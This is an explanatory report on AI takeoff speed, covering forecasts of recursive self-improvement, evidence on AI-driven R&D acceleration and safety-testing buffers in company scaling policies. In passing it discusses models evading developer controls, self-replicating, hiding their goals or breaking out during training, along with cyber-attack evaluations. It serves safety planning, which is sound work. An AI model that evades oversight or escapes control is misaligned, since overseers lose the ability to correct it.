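Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about past progress. When they continued the discussion with Cotra later that September, Christiano said that Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been. Christiano had already attributed its gains to a large laboratory entering a field previously led by individual programmers. In November, Yudkowsky cited EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames. He said that, if the report was true, it falsified Christiano's view for some of the most advanced AI research. Yudkowsky had also recently noted one small piece of evidence in Christiano's favour.

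They did settle on one bet, which Christiano recorded in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They bet on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Because Yudkowsky's figure was twice as high, a gold medal would double his credibility relative to Christiano's, which Christiano counted as one bit of credit. Without one, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit.

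Christiano said that losing the bet might raise his estimate of the chance of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He also warned that the bet was a poor test of their main disagreement. Little money had gone into machine theorem-proving, so there was no clear trend to extrapolate, and the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields.

Yudkowsky won the bet in July 2025, when experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A commenter on Christiano's post reported that he had confirmed the outcome on a public prediction market. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals show little about progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Gold is also a fixed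 threshold, which AI could reach through fast, smooth progress as well as through a jump. The result supports Yudkowsky's view that AI would improve sooner than Christiano expected, but it leaves open whether the improvement will be sudden.

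## The view that growth is smooth but too fast to answer

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about whether AI progress will include a sudden jump. Other researchers worry more about its speed. They think capabilities could rise smoothly and still pass several dangerous levels before anyone can respond, because AI systems will do a growing share of the research that improves AI.

### How a smooth curve becomes a jump

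Smooth growth can look like a jump to people who check it too rarely. If effective compute grows 4% a day, a daily plot shows no break, but a committee that meets once a quarter sees a 35-fold rise between meetings.

Suppose also that a model becomes dangerous at hacking at 5x its capability at the last meeting, at designing pathogens at 10x, and at evading its developer's controls at 20x. With growth of 4% a day, it reaches these levels on about days 41, 59 and 76. The committee approves everything on day 0 and faces all three emergencies when it meets again on day 91.

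In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

### Models of AI that improves AI

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, models this process. In the model, the effective compute of the largest training run depends on the budget, the computation each dollar buys and the efficiency of the methods. Effective compute determines what share of human cognitive work AI can do. As that share rises, AI does more of the work of designing chips and finding better methods, and investors spend more because AI earns more. All of this increases the effective compute of the next training run, which raises the share further.

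Davidson's model has no sudden jumps. His median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive work to being able to automate all of it. He put the chance of this taking less than a year at about one in four, and less than three months at about one in ten. His median estimate of the gap was thirteen doublings, which over three years means one doubling roughly every three months. If the transition takes only three months, all thirteen doublings could happen between two quarterly meetings.

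The size of the gap is a weak point in the argument. AI has not yet automated most of the economy, so Davidson had to estimate the gap from indirect evidence, such as how ability varies with brain size in animals. If the true gap is half as large as the estimate, the transition takes roughly half as long.

#### Returns to research effort

Daniel Eth and Davidson narrowed the question in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) to whether better software alone could produce runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips. If AI systems can do everything that human AI researchers do, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software faster. But good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

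Which effect is stronger depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling that total makes the software four times as efficient.

To double software efficiency once, total research effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each time efficiency doubles, the AI researchers also work twice as fast. So each doubling takes this many times as long as the one before:

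**2^(1/*r* − 1)**

If *r* is 1, this equals 1 and the software improves at a constant exponential rate. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if it is below 1, progress continues but each doubling takes longer.

Suppose the first doubling takes three months, AI does all the research, and *r* stays constant. The growth between quarterly meetings is then:

| Quarter | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
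|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2x | 2x | 2x |
| Second | 1.7x | 2x | 2.5x |
| Third | 1.5x | 2x | 3.7x |
| Fourth | 1.4x | 2x | 10x |
| Whole year | 7.6x | 16x | 187x |

After two quarters the three cases still look much alike, and errors in measuring effective compute could easily hide the difference. Suppose an alarm goes off at the second meeting and the safeguards take six months to arrive. In that time the software improves 4x if *r* is 1 and 38x if *r* is 1.5, so a 16x safety buffer would be enough in the first case but far too small in the second.

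Estimates of *r* vary widely. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI trends, measured it in older areas of software and found about 0.8 for a chess program, about 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, and values above 1 for most of the others. In a companion paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a median of 1.2. This range allows for both runaway growth (above 1) and a slowdown (below 1). They estimated a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

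The main objection is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. If a laboratory has a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers will be waiting for chips. Training a new model also takes months. Eth and Davidson expect retraining to slow an explosion but not prevent it, partly because better methods also shorten training runs. They accept that returns must eventually fall as software approaches its limits. But by then, software may already have passed the levels that matter for safety.

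William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse apply the argument to technology in general in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They estimate that the total research effort AI can supply is growing more than 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. Once AI can do research as well as people, it could therefore compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. They imagine the events of the past century happening ten times faster while people think and deliberate at their usual speed, so that the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis last little more than one day.

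They conclude that governments would face new weapons, new ways to seize power and other problems at about the same time, and should prepare for some of them now. Progress is likely to be less compressed outside software, where running clinical trials and building factories take time however many researchers there are.

### Is AI speeding up AI research yet?

In June 2026 Anthropic argued in *When AI Builds Itself* that its work was heading towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its successors with little human help. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

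Producing more code does not speed up research by the same factor. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people at Anthropic could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, so review became the bottleneck. If writing code takes half of a team's time and AI makes it eight times faster, the team works only about 1.8 times faster.

In September Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index built from internal work records. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company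 acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Because the index measures who does the work, Claude's share could also rise without the company working any faster.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made the stronger claim that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, raised the same concern that month in a paper with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others.

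Others drew less dramatic conclusions from the evidence. Cunningham and colleagues argued in September that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough for runaway growth, and the writer Ramez Naam saw no explosion in the laboratories' own charts. Anthropic had reported in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model, that it found no sustained doubling of its pace.

#### An outside look at Anthropic

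The best evidence came in November from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Its researchers spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x.

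The estimate relies heavily on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

The estimated speed-up varied from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4x when it included other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would exaggerate the speed-up (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these informal polls as very weak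 evidence.

Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. He defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

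METR's report weakens the September objections without refuting them. A doubled pace is roughly what Anthropic had earlier said it did not see. But a company can double its pace once by adopting a useful tool and then stay at the new speed. Runaway growth requires the pace to keep increasing, and one year of data cannot show that. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

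METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for doubled progress set in its own Responsible Scaling Policy. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year. The acceleration compounds only if *r* is above 1.

The report does show how late an outsider may learn of a change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed apart from one step up. The unreleased models made the acceleration much clearer. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research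 group says*. A regulator relying on released models and published reports would have been using an out-of-date growth rate.

### Calls to slow the pace

If growth is too fast, one answer is to slow it down. In June Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development. In September Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

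OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry regulate itself and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race.

In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and proposed laws that would include a speed limit on self-improvement. A company would have to wait, he suggested for 60 to 90 days, before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which it can extend, and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

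Suppose each new model doubles effective compute, and nobody can build it without help from the one before. A 90-day wait before using each model for research then allows at most about one doubling per quarter, a 60-day wait about one and a half, and a 14-day wait about six and a half, or roughly a 90-fold increase. The 14-day wait would therefore hardly restrain the fast growth it is meant to prevent, though it would still give staff two weeks to examine each model.

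A waiting period also limits how often steps happen, not how large they are. If one model brought a 100x gain, the wait would begin only after that gain. Waiting would help with fast, smooth growth, but it would be nearly useless against the jump that Yudkowsky expects unless people could safely examine the new model during the wait. Some critics want a ban instead. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported that Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a ban with Senator Bernie Sanders, called for outlawing "AI too powerful for humans to control".

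### What would tell the positions apart

Before each training run, a company could write down the scores it expects from the new model. Afterwards it could compare them with the actual scores and record how long each doubling of effective compute took.

If the forecasts hold and doubling times stay about the same, the steps are as manageable as Christiano hopes. If the forecasts hold but doubling times keep shrinking while chips and staff grow at their usual rate, growth is smooth but becoming too fast to answer. If a model far exceeds its forecast, and better testing or a larger research effort doesn't explain the gap, it has made the kind of jump that Yudkowsky and Soares predict. None of these results would show whether a model was hiding its goals, since that danger can appear abruptly in any of these cases.

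The record would need to include unreleased models and cover several generations. It also depends on tests that can still measure the strongest systems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these tests are getting harder to make. In the worked example with *r* at 1.5, a committee might not be confident that growth was speeding up until its third meeting, when it saw a rise of 3.7x. The next quarter would bring the tenfold rise, so safeguards that take six months would arrive too late.

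## How large the steps have been so far

Nobody has kept such a forecasting record for the whole industry, but researchers have tested enough past models to estimate how large the steps were. Broad measures of AI ability have risen fairly smoothly since 2023, apart from one large step in late 2024 and possibly another in November 2026. Individual skills have often gone from weak to strong within a few months, and experienced forecasters have failed to predict some of these rises.

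### Sudden advances in older technologies

Shah and colleagues relied on a historical search by AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI might develop. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* measures each advance by how many years ahead of the previous trend it arrived. If a record had been rising by one unit a year and a single invention raised it by fifty, that invention would count as about fifty years of progress at once. The group called 10 to 100 years a moderate discontinuity and anything above that a large one.

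*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends in 21 case studies. Twenty trends contained a discontinuity of at least ten years of progress, and fifteen contained a large one. Not all of these were clear breaks from the earlier trend. Counting only clear breaks, the paper found ten events across 37 trends that each brought more than a century of progress, including the first nuclear weapons, measured by explosive power per kilogram.

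These figures probably overstate how common jumps are. AI Impacts (2019) started from about ninety suggestions, many from answers to questions on Facebook and Quora. AI Impacts (2015) explains that the group chose trends it thought might contain large discontinuities, so the result is a loose upper bound.

The study also uses too coarse a scale for AI safety. On the Epoch AI index described below, the best conventional models improved by about 6 points a year. Ten years at that rate would be 60 points, more than the rise of about 50 from GPT-4 in 2023 to the best model of November 2026. No AI step so far would count even as moderate, yet a step worth one year of progress could defeat a safety plan that needs six months' warning. The history is therefore some evidence that extreme jumps are rare, but it has little bearing on smaller ones.

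### Predictable loss and surprising abilities

During training, developers track a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls so regularly as compute grows that developers can forecast it before a training run. Ganguli, Hernandez, Lovitt and colleagues pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that a forecast of loss is a poor guide to what a model will be able to do. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 8% with 13 billion weights and 80% with 175 billion.

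Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They also suggested that all-or-nothing scoring might be hiding gradual improvement.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that apparent jumps in ability can come from how tests are scored. They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. When they gave GPT-3 credit for partly correct arithmetic, its improvement looked smooth.

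Loss can help predict the surge on a task like the ten-step one described earlier, if each step is one correct token, meaning a word or part of a word. If the loss per token is *L*, the model gets a typical token right with probability e^(−*L*), and all ten with probability e^(−10*L*). Suppose also that each tenfold increase in compute halves the loss:

| Compute | Loss per token | One token right | All ten right |
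|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 10x | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 100x | 0.2 | 82% | 13.5% |
| 1,000x | 0.1 | 90% | 36.8% |
| 10,000x | 0.05 | 95% | 60.7% |

The first model succeeds about once in 3,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly score zero on a 100-question test. The score rises fastest when the loss is about one divided by the number of tokens, which is 0.1 here. A tester who knew the length of the task and the trend in loss could therefore estimate when the score would rise fastest.

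Schaeffer and colleagues showed that better measurement can give advance warning of some surges, and other researchers have since tried to use this. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu, Han and colleagues (2023) counted how many attempts a model needs before it succeeds, which reveals success rates far too low for an ordinary test to detect. They predicted a small model's score on a coding test before training it, and were off by about five percentage points. Rare successes can also be dangerous, since an attacker who can check results automatically can let a model try 3,000 times.

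In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng, Dong and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks, models do no better than chance until their loss falls below a certain level, even when the scoring gives partial credit. Nobody can yet predict whether a given dangerous skill will behave this way.

Like those Shah and colleagues reported, the early examples left gaps between model sizes. The two largest versions of GPT-3 differed in size by a factor of thirteen.

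### The Epoch index, record by record

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It uses a statistical model to estimate each benchmark's difficulty from the results of AI models tested on several benchmarks, and then gives each AI model a score. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

The best score rose slowly at first, from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fifteen months later. The table lists each new record after that, using Epoch AI data.

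| Model | Release | Score | Step | Months since last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| o3-pro | Jun 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
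| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Mar 2026 | 158.6 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The two largest steps came with o1-mini and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Together they added 12.7 points in six months, which would take non-reasoning models about two years at their rate of 6 points a year. The gain was hard to predict from training compute because it came mainly from a new kind of post-training.

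For someone who expected 6 points a year, o1-mini arrived about ten and a half months early. If effective compute was growing 9x a year, that put the model about 7x ahead of expectations, and at 35x a year, about 23x ahead. Both figures exceed a small jump. Together, the two models were roughly 35x to 315x ahead of the old trend, about the size of a large jump. This conversion is rough because it assumes the old trend in scores reflected one of those two growth rates.

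The eleven records that followed raised the best score by an average of 1.8 points each, and none raised it by more than 3.2. But progress stayed faster than before. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Another Epoch AI analysis instead finds that growth became 90% faster in April 2024, five months before o1-mini. The same data can look like a sudden step or a change of slope, depending on how the analyst fits the trend lines.

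Individual steps are also hard to measure. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.0 to 164.9, is wider than any step in the table except the first two.

The record also doesn't show how large a step each developer takes, because several companies take turns setting it. Google DeepMind's best score went from 145.8 in June 2025 to 153.1 in November, a rise of 7.2 points in one release. That is larger than any step in the table, but a trend of 14 points a year would have added 6.4 points over the same period. The step was large mainly because the gap between releases was long, so by this report's definition it was not a jump. A company's safety tests still have to work across the whole 7.2-point rise.

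The latest figure is harder to interpret. Globaia, which charts AI trends from other organisations' data, gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November 2026, up from a best score of 166 about ten weeks earlier, in September. Some of this apparent eight-point rise may come from Epoch AI recalculating the whole index as it adds models, which can shift older scores by a few points. For example, Globaia's chart has GPT-4 at 122, four points lower than Epoch AI's earlier table.

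### Steps inside one company

Public records also miss models that a company keeps to itself or shares with only a few customers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it reported that its best models had been improving by about 13.6 points a year on its own version of the index. Opus 4.7 was 1 point above that trend, but Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations, was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead.

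Anthropic's estimates of the change in slope at Mythos Preview ranged from 1.86x to 4.28x. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (Forecasting AI Futures) uses the highest estimate to equate the step with about 8.6 months of earlier progress, but cautions that it may misread the chart. The lowest estimate would give less than four months.

METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, which again raises the question of whether this was a one-time jump or a lasting increase. According to Globaia, METR's fit shows scores rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 since. A safety buffer has to absorb a one-time jump only once, but if the faster pace lasts, every later interval between tests will contain twice as much progress as before.

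METR offered two explanations for why adding other companies' models lowers the estimated speed-up to 1.4x. Anthropic may have trailed its rivals in 2025, in which case part of its gain came from catching up and 1.4x is closer to the truth. Or the rivals' earlier models may have been better tuned to the benchmarks, in which case 1.4x is too low.

Anthropic's internal steps were also frequent. The Indian Express reports that three of the unreleased models METR examined finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So people with access to internal data could still disagree about whether the warning should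 have been triggered.

### Time horizons

METR defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time people took.

How fast it grows depends on the starting date. METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks in January 2026, and its estimates give the following growth rates:

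| Period | Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 1.9x | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.6x | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 4.1x | 17x |

If a company needs six months to prepare safeguards and sets its alarm at a quarter of the dangerous task length, it has enough time at the two slower growth rates but not at the fastest.

In METR's January estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 320 minutes. Extrapolating from the earlier model would have given about 160 minutes at the growth rate since 2019 and about 500 at the rate since 2024. A forecast would have depended on the period chosen, and the actual result fell between the two forecasts.

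By April 2026 the best model had a time horizon of about 17 hours, but METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its task set contains too few long tasks. A model at 20 hours and one at 60 could be hard to tell apart, so the next jump may not show in the figures. METR also warns in its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may skip some releases for lack of capacity. Skipping a release can make two ordinary steps look like one large one.

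### Sharp rises on single tests

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 solved fewer than 10% of them in early 2026, GPT-5.5 solved about 75%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 88%. Epoch AI corrected many of the problems in June, so the earliest score may not be strictly comparable with the others.

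This rise is roughly what steady general progress would produce. In Epoch AI's statistical model, an AI's chance of solving a problem follows an S-shaped curve that depends on how far its ability exceeds the problem's difficulty. Opus 4.5 scores 150.0 on the index and Fable 5 scores 162.5. An S-curve fitted to their solve rates of 10% and 88% predicts that GPT-5.5, at 158.7, would solve about 67% of the problems. It solved 75%, a difference of only three or four problems. Scores on tests whose problems are about equally hard tend to rise steeply even when general ability climbs at a constant rate.

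The same contrast appears in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack from start to finish. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), every model had the same limit on how much text it could process, and the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 over eighteen months of releases. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed the entire attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

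Opus 4.6 has two averages, 9.8 and 16 steps, because AISI allowed it to process more text in the later comparison. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, so comparing it with the 9.8 figure makes the improvement look twice as large as it was. The six-step difference is moderate, but it raised the share of successful attacks from zero to nearly one in three.

A single upgrade can also improve some skills much more than others. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. On a test of long programming tasks, the score rose from 56.3% to 69.9%. Anthropic said the improvement in controlling robots extended to tasks it had not explicitly trained the model on. This is a mild example of the carry-over to untrained skills that Soares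 expects, though Fable 5.1 was weak at controlling robots and had plenty of room to improve.

### Forecasts against outcomes

Simple extrapolation has worked well for the index between large steps. Suppose a forecaster in August 2025 had drawn a straight line through the scores of o1-mini and GPT-5, which rises by 14.8 points a year:

| Month | Extrapolated best score | Reported best score |
|---|---|---|
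| June 2026 | 162.4 | 162.5 |
| September 2026 | 165.9 | 166 |
| November 2026 | about 169 | 174 |

The first two forecasts are almost exact. The third is five points too low, or about four months of progress, though the recalculation of the index may explain some of the difference. A line drawn in June 2024 at the non-reasoning models' rate of 6 points a year would have given about 142 for June 2026, twenty points too low.

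Forecasters who did more than extend a straight line have also missed changes of pace. The forecaster at Forecasting AI Futures wrote about the future pace of development just before Mythos Preview, and said he had completely failed to anticipate that step. thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety group Redwood Research, expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Globaia reports that three months before METR's finding, even the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project, a group known for predicting rapid progress, put the chance of a pace as fast as the one METR found at less than 4%.

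These cases do not show how often forecasts fail, because people write more about surprises than about forecasts that came true. METR's finding is also uncertain, and Greenblatt would have been right if the true value were at the bottom of its range.

Revenue from AI products, which Christiano wanted to watch for sudden leaps, has not settled the matter either. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised 8x in 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic about 10x. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, combined growth could accelerate without either company growing faster, and a forecast based only on the total would have missed the acceleration.

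### The total or the dangerous skill

The index helps estimate when the next generation of models will arrive and roughly how strong it will be. But a capability threshold usually concerns one skill, and a model's overall score can be a poor guide to that skill. GPT-6 Astra raised the best overall score from 164 to 166 in September 2026. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives it 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. The gap between Astra's two scores equals about five months of average progress.

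In the same release, OpenAI called Astra a "significant jump in cyber capabilities" and said it had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Without its production safeguards, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous best model for such work, had scored 78.5%. Because Astra's score was perfect, testers can't tell from it how far the model's ability extends beyond the test. On the general index, Astra was only four points ahead of Sol, so a regulator watching the index would have seen ordinary progress.

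The total can also exaggerate the size of a step. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, so any jump in November was far from extreme.

For a dangerous skill, the relevant measure is therefore how long it takes to go from barely detectable to reliable. If a hacking skill follows the same S-curve as FrontierMath Tier 4, going from 10% to 90% success takes about 13 points of general progress. That would take eleven months at 14 points a year, and less than five and a half at the 29 points a year that METR measured inside Anthropic. At the faster rate, a company that needs six months to build safeguards would finish them after the skill had become reliable. Epoch AI now publishes a separate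 index for cyber skills, listed in its *Data Insights*, so testers can follow that curve directly. A company that wants the same warning for another dangerous skill has to start measuring it while models are still bad at it.

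## Test intervals and safety buffers in company frameworks

A company that wants to catch a dangerous skill early has to decide how often to test for it and how far below the dangerous level a test should trigger a warning. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, gave a figure for each. Those figures imply that the policy could handle only a very small unexpected jump in capability. Anthropic has since dropped both figures.

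### The 2023 protocol

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its own models at ASL-2 at the time. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Before training a model at that level, Anthropic needed stronger security against theft. Before letting anyone use it, Anthropic also had to show that experts could not get it to give dangerous help.

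The tests after every 4x rise in effective compute applied even in the middle of a training run. Staff would also test every three months to catch improvements in post-training and tools. Good tests take a long time, so the gap between the 4x interval and the 6x buffer was meant to let training continue while they ran.

If the alarm sounded and the next level's security was ready, Anthropic would switch it on and continue. Otherwise it would pause training and study the model, and what it did next depended on what it found:

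- If the tests had been too cautious and the model was nowhere near the next level, Anthropic would write new tests and resume.
- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the new security was in place.
- If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights at once. Its leaders would decide whether to delete them, and the company would then change the policy, for example by testing more often.
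- If a model already on sale proved more capable than its tests had shown, Anthropic would stop adding customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

The lockdown is the step that matters most after a jump in capability, because it applies when the buffer has already failed. It suits ASL-3 fairly well, since Anthropic expected the danger at that level to come mainly from theft and thought an ASL-3 model unlikely to get past even simple security by itself. A lockdown would be much less useful against a model that could break out during training.

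Anthropic counted a test as too cautious if it left a buffer of more than 6x, so the company would have corrected any larger buffer that arose by accident. This rule leaves less room for sudden jumps in capability.

### How large a surprise the 2023 rules could take

Suppose a model scores just below the alarm level on one test. Effective compute then rises 4x before the next test, which triggers the alarm. That leaves 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5x of the 6x buffer.

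Training continues during the tests, which uses up part of the 1.5x margin. If the tests take a month and effective compute grows 9x a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, it grows another 1.2x before anyone has the results, which leaves 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25x. In the terms of the jump tolerance formula, the buffer is 2.58 doublings, the interval takes 2 and the month of testing takes 0.26, so about a third of a doubling remains. Because of the pause, response time uses up none of the buffer.

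Anthropic's policy could guarantee safety only against unpredicted jumps of up to 1.25x, or a little over five weeks of ordinary progress. If Anthropic had stopped training during tests, the limit would have been 1.5x at any growth rate.

The quarterly tests could have improved on this, because effective compute growing at 9x a year takes more than seven months to grow 4x, and a test would come after three. But Anthropic described the quarterly tests as a check on post-training and tools, and did not make clear whether they also applied to a model still in training. The table shows the tolerance under both readings, assuming a month of testing while training continues.

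| Growth in effective compute per year | Growth during a month of tests | Tolerance if only the 4x rule applies | Tolerance if quarterly tests cover everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9x | 1.20x | 1.25x | 2.9x |
| 35x | 1.34x | 1.12x | 1.8x |
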